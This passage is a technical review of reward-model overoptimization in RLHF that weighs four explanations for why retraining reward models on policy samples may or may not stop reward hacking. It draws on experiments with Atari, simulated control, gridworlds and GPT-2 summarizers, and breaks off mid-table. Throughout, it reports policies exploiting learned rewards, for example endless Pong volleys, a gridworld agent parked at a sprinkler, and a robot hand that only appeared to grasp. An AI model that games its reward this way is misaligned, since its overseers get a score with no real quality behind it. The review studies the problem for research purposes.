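# Retraining Reward Models on Policy Samples as a Test of Why Overoptimization Happens

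## How reward models are retrained on policy samples, and what each explanation predicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Collecting a judgement on every answer the model produces in training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but if training goes on for long, the score often keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

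A common explanation for overoptimization is distribution shift. The reward model learns from one set of outputs, but training pushes the language model towards others, which the reward model scores unreliably. The suggested remedy is to collect new judgements on the language model's current outputs and retrain the reward model on them, which also tests the explanation. If unfamiliar outputs are the whole problem, retraining should stop overoptimization, so if it continues, something else is contributing. The result is hard to interpret, though, because retraining a reward model usually involves several other changes.

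### Comparisons, scores and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called a policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The starting policy is the model before reinforcement learning, usually one fine-tuned on example answers (a supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, model). The optimized policy is the model after training against the reward model.

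Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Asked who is president of South Africa, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the dataset records only the preference, not the reason for it. The reward model has to infer from thousands of other comparisons whether the person preferred that answer for its correct name, its caution, or simply its greater length.

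Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

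Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Each newly trained reward model therefore has its own arbitrary zero, and scores from different rounds of retraining can't be compared directly.

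The second stage trains the policy $\pi$ to earn high scores without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting policy. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

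averaged over prompts. The KL divergence, in units called nats, expresses how far the policy has moved, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps. The exact solution has a simple form, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use as an idealized picture of the whole process:

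$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales, so errors in the score are exponentiated too. With $\tau = 0.2$, overrating an answer by one point inflates its odds against an accurately scored answer by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

### Overoptimization with a known true reward

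According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model nearly always raises that model's score, but quality as judged by people improves only at first and often falls afterward. Plotting the fall requires reliable human ratings at many points along many training runs, which few groups can afford.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human annotators by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized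 policies against the small models and measured the gold score at every stage. Their GPT-3-family models are long obsolete, but the design is still the standard setup for studying overoptimization. Coste and colleagues repeated it with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time.

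The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy and $R$ is zero there. The coefficient $\alpha$ captures the early gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ the drag that builds up later. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a reward model with a smaller $\beta$ allows training to go further before quality turns down. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$.

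They also interpreted the two coefficients. If the reward model's score were the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, part of the optimization would go into selecting outputs with favorable noise, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Since it did fall, there had to be another kind of error, which Gao and colleagues expected to be mainly failure outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training samples, the reward model may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. This was an interpretation of the curves, and they did not retrain a reward model on the new outputs to see whether the fall went away.

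### One round of iterated RLHF

Iterated RLHF repeatedly retrains the reward model on policy samples. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the procedure as an algorithm with explicit choices at several points. Each round runs as follows.

1. Draw two answers to each prompt from the policy as the previous round left it. In the first round these are starting-policy samples, and from the second round on they are optimized-policy samples.
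2. Have the labeller pick the better of each pair. The labeller may be a person, another language model or, in a simulation, the gold reward model.
3. Combine the fresh labels with the old ones. The options are to pool everything, to keep only the newest batch, or to draw a mixture of fixed size from all batches.
4. Train a new reward model on the result. Wolf and colleagues begin each time from the same pretrained checkpoint, so nothing carries over from the last reward model except through the data, unless the experimenter averages several rounds' models together.
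5. Optimize the policy against the new reward model. The policy may go back to the starting policy first, carry on from where it stood, or begin from a blend of earlier policies.

Some developers run this loop a handful of times, months apart. Others update the reward model so often that it trains nearly alongside the policy, which is usually called online RLHF. Many papers call the samples in the first step "on-policy", but Dandapanthula and colleagues use that term for samples from the policy before optimization.

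*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued for this loop because a frozen reward model gets no new feedback to correct the loopholes that the policy discovers. With feedback during training, the reward model can adapt to the situations the policy now visits, and the person giving feedback can spot and mark down exploits, which are outputs that score higher than they deserve.

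Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for such a loop. Split a journey of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, and assume that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy. Then the gold score at the end is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

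Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ but doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so any loss from ordinary noise remains. Each extra round adds less than the one before: the second adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The paper did not test the formula's two assumptions, and it warned that the formula must break down for very short rounds.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, that fresh labels restore the reward model completely each time. Wolf and colleagues are more neutral and leave open whether retraining resolves overoptimization, only postpones it, or keeps it going in a cycle of changing forms.

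### Four explanations

Leike and colleagues noted that with unlimited data from the right distribution and enough model capacity, a reward model can learn the correct reward function; in the extreme case, it could be a lookup table. In practice, the data may come from the wrong distribution, the model may lack capacity, or the labels, which Leike and colleagues assume are correct, may be wrong. Data is also always limited, so the policy always trains against a reward model with some errors left in it. Extending the length example shows how these four problems differ. Suppose that quality rises with length up to 300 words and falls after that, and that the starting policy mostly writes answers of 50 to 200 words.

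The simplest distribution-shift explanation is **missing coverage**, meaning that the labelled data doesn't include answers like the ones the policy now writes. Suppose nearly all the labelled answers are short, and the reward model learns from them that longer is better. The policy then moves to 800-word answers, but none of the labelled answers are that long. If this explanation is right, labelling 800-word answers is enough to correct the reward model.

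A reward model can misjudge outputs that the starting policy already produces, if they are too rare for many to be labeled. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a simplified case in which the starting policy almost always gives a good output and occasionally a bad one, while the reward model mistakenly prefers the bad ones. Suppose the bad outputs have a true reward of −1 and a score of +1, the good output has 0 for both, and the starting policy produces bad outputs 1 percent of the time. The reward model then looks accurate on starting-policy samples, with a mean squared error of 0.04, and a hundred labeled samples would include about one bad output. Optimizing with $\tau = 0.2$ multiplies the odds of a bad output by 148, so the optimized policy produces bad outputs 60 percent of the time.

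*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also challenges the idea that distance from the starting distribution causes error. It argues that a reward model can already have a large error close to that distribution, and that optimization exploits the error by concentrating probability there. A derivation in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that errors among the highest-scoring outputs do by far the most damage, and that a reward model with such errors can look acceptable at small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. "Coverage" therefore has to mean labels on the outputs that optimization will favour, whether they are near the starting distribution or far from it.

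**Misspecification.** Suppose the reward model can relate length to quality only by a straight line. The line slopes up when the model is trained on short answers, but down when it is retrained on 800-word answers, so the next policy becomes too terse. Pooling the data gives a compromise line that is wrong at both ends. More correct labels don't help, because the model cannot represent a peak. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a shift in outputs that does lasting harm because the reward model cannot match the true reward everywhere, so the best-fitting version changes with the policy even when data are unlimited. On this account, shift and misspecification act together, so they are not always rival explanations.

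Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulated a policy choosing points in a ten-dimensional space where true utility formed one sharp peak. They retrained the reward model, a neural network with two layers of 32 units, on exact utility values at each of 4,000 iterations. The policy approached the peak and then drifted away, even though every label was correct and fresh. The drift was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the peak, and enlarging the network could help substantially. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the drift to a feedback loop in which the policy's outputs determine where the next reward model gets its data, and retraining on exploitative outputs reinforces the errors behind them. It is harder to attribute the drift to misspecification alone because the network trained on only the 50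 most recent samples. Labels from elsewhere soon dropped out, and forgetting could produce some of the same drift.

**Shared blind spots.** Suppose instead that the labellers skim, and mark a padded answer as better because its eight hundred confident words impress them. New labels on samples from the optimized policy then also favour padding, and since the data now contains many more padded answers, the retrained reward model may favour padding more strongly than before. Gao and colleagues named the mismatch between labels and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work, distinct from the mismatch between reward model and labels. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold reward model cannot reproduce this problem, because its labels are correct by definition in the simulation. Simulated retraining can therefore test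 the other three explanations but not this one.

**Adversarial dynamics.** Suppose the labels are right, the reward model is flexible, and retraining fixes the length problem. The next policy exploits bulleted lists instead, and once new labels correct that, a later one exploits an authoritative tone. Repair and exploitation alternate because every new reward model has some errors and optimization searches for them. The policy doesn't need to understand what it is doing. *Optimizing the Score* points out that the training method only has to be able to produce the relevant behaviour and favour it. Gao and colleagues reserved the term "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, and they thought their 2022 models too weak for that, but the alternation can happen without such manipulation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), says that updating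 the policy and evaluator together reduces distribution shift, but warns that the two may settle into a new and better-disguised form of the same problem.

The adversarial and coverage explanations differ mainly in how many exploits they assume exist and how many each round of retraining removes. If there are few exploits, a few rounds will remove them all, and the coverage explanation is right. If there are many and each repair removes only one, retraining may exhaust any labelling budget before it finishes. Leike and colleagues raised the same concern about deliberately searching for a reward model's failures and labelling them, which may require more data than anyone can afford even if it works.

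### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different results after retraining. In the table, "gap" means the difference between the reward model's score and true quality on optimized-policy samples, with both on a common scale. Gao and colleagues did this by setting the starting policy's average score to zero for every reward model. Without a step like this, the gap may change between rounds only because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

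| Explanation | Does the old exploit vanish? | Does a new one appear? | Does the gap shrink over rounds? | Does an independent and better judge agree with the labeller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Yes | Early on, where labels are still thin; less with each round | Yes, towards zero | Yes |
| Misspecification | Often, but it can return when the training data move on | Yes, wherever the fit has got worse | It falls, then levels off above zero; a larger reward model lowers the floor | Yes |
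| Shared blind spot | No, and it may grow stronger | Not necessarily | Measured against the labeller, yes; against true quality, no | No, and they disagree about the exploit |
| Adversarial dynamics | Yes | Yes, in every round, and often harder to spot | It drops at each retraining and reopens during each optimization | Yes, until an exploit also fools the labeller |

These predictions are tentative until the retraining experiments test them, and some are less certain than others. The first column mainly separates shared blind spots from the other three explanations, so all three remain possible when a known exploit disappears, which is the easiest result to observe and the one developers most often report. The third column is less decisive than it looks. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, progress slows after a few rounds even if fresh labels fully restore the reward model each time,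 so misspecification and pure missing coverage both predict a curve that flattens in round four. Telling them apart requires repeating the loop with a larger reward model to see whether the floor drops, or checking whether the retrained reward model has become worse on starting-policy samples.

Filling in the last column requires a judge who is better than the labeller at whatever the labeller gets wrong. A checker may be enough for a mathematical answer or a computer program. An essay might need an expert with hours to spend, because a second labeller from the same pool, working under the same time limit, would probably make the same mistakes.

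### Why "retraining helped" is not yet an answer

When a team retrains its reward model on samples from the optimized policy and then trains the policy again, it probably changes at least two things besides coverage. Any of these changes might explain why the answers improve, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that missing coverage was the cause.

Retraining may help simply because it adds data. If the team pools its labels, the fourth reward model trains on four times as many comparisons as the first. Gao and colleagues found that, for a reward model of fixed size, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Four passes over the same dataset did no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. They also saw very little learning from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the size of the reward model.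 If that threshold holds elsewhere, a loop that pools 1,000 new comparisons a round would pass it around the second or third round, and the jump in quality would look like an effect of fresh samples.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show roughly how much more data alone can help. They updated the gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and drew all the answers, for up to 300,000 comparisons, from one fixed policy. The achievable gain in true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. For a given $M$, more optimization increases true reward until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Past that point, only more comparisons increase the achievable gain, and they do so slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons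 to 4,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 10 percent.

Their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs to label knows nothing about the rewards. Retraining on samples from the optimized policy deliberately violates that assumption, because earlier labels shaped the policy that generates the new pairs. The law is therefore a useful baseline for how much extra labels help when the pairs are chosen without using reward information, though it describes growth rates, and small datasets may behave less smoothly.

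The control for this is to retrain a second reward model with the same number of new labels on samples from the starting policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues make a comparison of this type, holding the label budget fixed and changing only the source of the labelled outputs. If both reward models lead to equally good policies, the improvement came from the extra data. If the reward model with labels on the outputs that optimization favours leads to a better policy, it matters which outputs are labelled. That result would count against data volume as the full explanation, but missing coverage and misspecification both predict it, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

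Many versions of the loop reset the policy to the starting policy at the beginning of each round, which erases any bad behavior it had learned. Comparing the new policy with the old, overoptimized one then confounds the effect of the better reward model with the effect of the reset. Skipping the reset can also mislead, because an overoptimized policy's outputs may vary too little for it to benefit from a repaired reward model, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the repair failed. The control is to reset the policy, train it for the same number of steps against the old reward model, and see whether the old exploit comes back. If it does, the reset alone does not explain any improvement under the new reward model.

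Loops also differ in their KL reference, which is easier to overlook. Some penalize distance from the original starting policy throughout, while others penalize distance from the policy that began the current round, as Wolf and colleagues do when they start a round from a blend of earlier policies. A moving reference resets the penalty each round, so the policy can keep moving away from the original. If the square roots of the KL distances add across rounds, as Gao and colleagues assumed, four rounds that each stay within 6.25 nats of their own reference can carry the policy 100 nats from where it started, since four times 2.5 is 10, and 10 squared is 100. An iterated run and a single run with nominally the same penalty may therefore end up at very different distances from the original policy.

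In the 2022 experiments, changing the strength of the KL penalty did not alter the gold score at a given KL distance, and a stronger penalty acted like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings. A run with a stronger penalty can look less overoptimized just because its policy has moved less far from the reference. The control is to use the same KL reference in both arms and compare the policies at equal distance from it. Combined with the other two controls, this means training two policies from the same starting point against two reward models that have equally many labels and differ only in which policy's outputs the labeller saw.

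## Atari games and simulated control: learned rewards with and without fresh labels

An early experiment came close to that comparison, though its policies played video games and moved simulated robots instead of writing text. A policy's output in these tasks is a trajectory, the sequence of situations it encounters and actions it takes. The tasks also have a true score, which researchers can hide during training, use to simulate a labeller who makes no mistakes, and use to evaluate the finished policy.

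### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. A labeller compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The reward model assigned a reward to every moment and was trained so that the total rewards of the two clips predicted the labeller's choice under the Bradley-Terry formula. Policy training, labelling and reward-model training ran at the same time. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and later ones used clips from the policy as it improved. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight.

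The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one variant, every comparison came from the start of training, so the reward model got no labels on anything the policy did later. Both versions used simulated labels. Each robotics task had 700 in both versions, while each Atari game had 5,500 in the full method and 5,000 in the variant. The variant performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, and the two sides repeated the same volley endlessly.

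Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift and say the reward model had learned only the part of the true reward visible early on. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones.

Labeller error can't explain any of the difference, and data volume can't explain much of it, since the two versions had almost the same number of labels. But the starting policy acted at random, so its samples differed from the optimized policy's about as much as they could. The reward model in the version with fresh labels also kept changing, which left the policy less time to exploit any particular error.

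### A finished reward model and a new player

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied the method to nine games, first training the policy to imitate an expert. In each of 500 iterations, the policy then played 100,000 steps against a fixed reward model, which was then updated on newly labelled clips. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 collected at the start and the rest at a rate that fell from roughly 50 per iteration to about 5. The labelled clips made up less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

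They then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with fresh labels in any game, even though the frozen model had learned from labels from every stage of training, including play by a good policy, and so should have made the game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse because it found loopholes in the reward model, and its predicted reward climbed while its score collapsed.

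Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to the timing of the learned rewards. These rewards generally matched the game score closely over intervals of 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye also award points so rarely that many pairs of clips contain none, so the labeller can only rate the two clips equal.

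With fresh labels these exploits did not last, because the labeller soon saw them in clips drawn at random from the agent's latest play. Scores sometimes fell for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. So exploitation and repair alternated to some extent, but a few labels per iteration were enough for repair to keep up.

The agents also optimized against the frozen reward model for 50 million steps, but against each reward model in the original runs for only 100,000 steps before the next update. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from changing the reward model regularly rather than from the new labels. Refitting the reward model at the same intervals on only the old labels would have tested this, but Ibarz and colleagues report no such run.

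Freezing a reward model is not always harmful. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) fitted reward models to data free of reward hacking in seven gridworld and simulated robot tasks, then froze them. Policies trained on the frozen models matched policies trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Performance collapsed where the frozen model had errors, and in one run with a simulated walking robot, the predicted return rose far above any return the robot could achieve.

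Ibarz and colleagues also ran the full loop with human labellers, and fresh labels did not always help. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive, although random labelling mistakes also hurt performance in that game. The labellers received new clips throughout but apparently kept judging them by the same standard. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward hacking persisted only when feedback was frozen. That is fair for errors the reward model made in learning from its labels, but the mismatch between the labels and the game score remained after every update.

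### The fresh-policy test

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, turned this kind of retraining into a systematic test. Their "sampler" is the policy that trains alongside the reward model and supplies the trajectories for labelling. When reward learning ends, they freeze the reward model and use it to train a new, randomly initialized policy, the "relearner". If the reward model has captured the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

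Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler trained for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the setting. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each learned reward. When the sampler trained for longer, it performed better but the relearners performed worse.

With 8 million steps, the labelled clips clustered around high-reward behaviour, while with 1 million they covered the whole range, which may explain the result. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the well-practised samplers left too few labels on the transition from bad running to good. A new policy starts out running badly, where the reward model gives it poor guidance.

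Retraining on policy samples may therefore make a reward model accurate only along the path that one policy took. The problem doesn't show in the sampler's own performance, because the sampler doesn't have to start over. Misspecification is an unlikely cause, because the true reward is essentially a linear function of what the reward model sees, and a network with two layers of 256 units can easily represent that.

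A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separated an inside room from an outside one. The true reward favoured staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the outside room got few labels, and single reward models sometimes scored cells there higher than any inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, these overestimates shrank and every relearner at least matched its sampler. The samplers' performance barely changed, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no benefit from averaging. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, giving the sampler more practice did not noticeably hurt the relearners. McKinney and colleagues caution that their fixes may not carry over to larger problems.

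A reward model's errors can originate in its training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that pick up on features which merely accompany good behaviour. Optimizing such a model drives the policy away from the training data, into regions where predicted reward is high and true reward is low. In these cases, the reward model's error causes the distribution shift as much as it results from it.

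One response is to label behaviour that no policy has produced yet. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) does this by generating informative hypothetical trajectories for the user to label. In simulated tests, including a car-racing game, the reward models transferred well to new environments, and the method exposed reward hacking before deployment. But it needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, which is hard to learn for complex visual tasks.

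### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written by hand. Such a proxy reward is often roughly right but exploitable. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), corrects it in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward, which in the first round is the proxy as written.
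2. Collect $k$ trajectories from this policy and $k$ from a reference policy, which can be mediocre, such as one that imitates a handful of demonstrations.
3. Have the labeller compare each trajectory from one policy with each from the other, which gives $k^2$ labels.
4. Fit a correction $g$, a neural network, to all the labels collected so far and add it to the original proxy. Then reset the policy and begin again.

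Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total correction along a trajectory $\tau$, the fitting step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}}+g) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The second term discourages any correction to the pairs in $D^+$, which the original proxy ranks correctly. The third term applies to the pairs in $D^-$, which the proxy ranks wrongly. It discourages raising the better trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the worse one's. Both penalties weaken as labels accumulate.

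Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks, with noisy labels simulated from the true reward.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | What the policy did | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | A sprinkler cell makes dry tomatoes look watered | Went to the sprinkler and stayed there | 361 |
| Merging cars onto a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Blocked the on-ramp | 361 |
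| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts treatment cost ahead of health | Saved money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns when infections were low | 6,241 |

The label counts overstate the variety of the data, since the 361 labels in a round of the gridworld task come from only 38 trajectories. Even so, two rounds put PBRR well ahead of every alternative, except in the traffic task, where it tied with a version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The repaired reward produced policies better than the reference in all four tasks.

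The alternatives also retrained on new labels every round, but they still sometimes failed in the gridworld. One of them, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method, learned a reward from scratch. After about 1,800 labels, it had learned to reward every entry into a tomato cell, although only the first visit to each tomato counts, and the next policy circled a single tomato. The method's performance rose and fell from round to round as new labels arrived, much as the adversarial explanation predicts.

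The other alternative came from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which also adds a learned correction to an existing reward. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version, the labeller compared trajectories from the current policy with one another. The first policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The labeller preferred trajectories that visited more of these three, so the correction raised the reward in that corner of the grid, and the next policy went there again. The compared trajectories never reached the tomatoes in the top half, so retraining kept producing policies that went to the same corner, even though every label was on optimized-policy samples.

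PBRR avoids this by comparing the current policy with a separate reference policy. When half of its comparisons were instead between samples from the current policy, early results got worse in the gridworld and pandemic tasks, though the pandemic policy eventually did better. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the sensible ones, so the reference seems to help more by visiting other situations than by behaving well.

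The outcome also depended on the loss. When PBRR used the same sampling but only the ordinary preference loss, it was less stable and had lower final performance in every task. In the gridworld, the correction then raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the next policy copied that behavior. PBRR's full loss adds penalties that prevent this by keeping the proxy's values wherever the labels give no reason to change them. This only helps if the proxy is informative, and the repair failed when the researchers replaced the proxy with a random network.

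PBRR can also stop improving too soon. Once the current policy outperforms the reference policy and the learned reward ranks the two correctly, new labels do little to change the reward, even if a better policy exists that uses behavior neither has tried.

Retraining can also fail for more mundane reasons. In *Residual Reward Models*, a reward model trained on demonstrations and then fine-tuned on preferences stopped learning almost immediately, because its gradients fell to nearly zero when the training loss changed. An experimenter who fine-tunes an old reward model could easily mistake this for a failure of the new labels.

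Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran the fresh-policy test, citing McKinney and colleagues' result. New policies with different random seeds reached near-optimal performance on the repaired rewards in the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks. When training ran longer than it had during repair, the pandemic policies improved and the traffic policies held steady, but the glucose policies got worse once training ran much longer. The researchers advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during repair.

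PBRR's rewards may have done better than those in HalfCheetah partly because PBRR resets the policy each round. Each repaired reward has to guide a policy from the beginning, so a reward that works only for an already skilled policy would fail visibly in the next round. The hand-written proxy may also have helped, because it supplies reasonable values in places that no labelled trajectory reached. No experiment separates these two effects.

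The decline in the glucose task looks like missing coverage, since the extra training could have led the policy to behaviour the labeller had never seen. But misspecification would produce the same decline, and the researchers did not label the deteriorated policy's behaviour and repair the reward again, which could have distinguished the two.

### How much carries over to language models

With simulated labels, missing coverage explains most of these results better than the other explanations. But the coverage that mattered went beyond the current policy's samples to include the early stages a new policy has to pass through and alternatives the current policy had stopped trying.

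A language model already writes competent answers before reinforcement learning, and a KL penalty usually keeps its later outputs close to those answers. Labels on samples from the starting policy are therefore far more relevant to later outputs than clips of a random Pong player are to good play. The failure in HalfCheetah would also be milder for developers who pool their labels across rounds than for those who keep only the newest batch, because the first batch covers the region where any new policy would start.

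Language models are also harder in other ways. A few labels per iteration were enough to correct the exploits in Atari as they appeared, but the games have a small set of actions and situations, and text offers far more ways to get a high score from a reward model without being good. The Atari result therefore gives little idea of how many rounds of retraining a chat model would need. The Atari reward models were small networks, mostly trained from scratch, and their errors on unfamiliar inputs may be quite different from those of a pretrained language model. Most of the labels also came from a known score, whereas people judging essays can make the same kind of mistake as the people who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong.

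The fresh-policy test transfers easily, with the starting policy replacing the random one. As McKinney and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who only wants the final policy can skip the test, because the reward model can be discarded once it has worked. The test matters when the developer wants to claim that retraining has fixed the reward model, or to reuse it on a new policy.

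## Chat models retrained in rounds with human labellers

Two years after the first Atari experiments, some of the same researchers tried the loop on a language model, using human labels. Text has no game score, so the finished models also had to be evaluated by human judges, who were often the same people who had labelled the training data.

### A summarizer that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

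The researchers collected labels in two ways. In the offline version, every label was on starting-policy samples, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the online version, labellers kept judging samples from the current policy as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, always on all the labels so far. The number of labels due before training episode $n$ was

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right),$$

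where $N_0$ is the number collected before training, $N$ the final total and $N_\pi$ the number of episodes, 2 million. Under this schedule, three quarters of the later labels arrive in the first half of training and only 1 percent in the last tenth, when the policy is likely to have moved furthest.

On the style tasks, fresh labels made little or no difference. With 5,000 labels each, judges' preferences between the online and offline models split 50–50 on happy continuations and 52–48 on descriptive ones. These tasks needed little data, as 5,000 labels did about as well as 20,000. A reward model that can already recognize a happy sentence after training on starting-policy samples has little to gain from more samples.

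The results for summaries were different. The table shows, for each alternative, the share of texts on which at least two of three labellers preferred the online model with 60,000 labels.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Offline model, 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| Online model, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Online model, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Online model first fine-tuned on human summaries, 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
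| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

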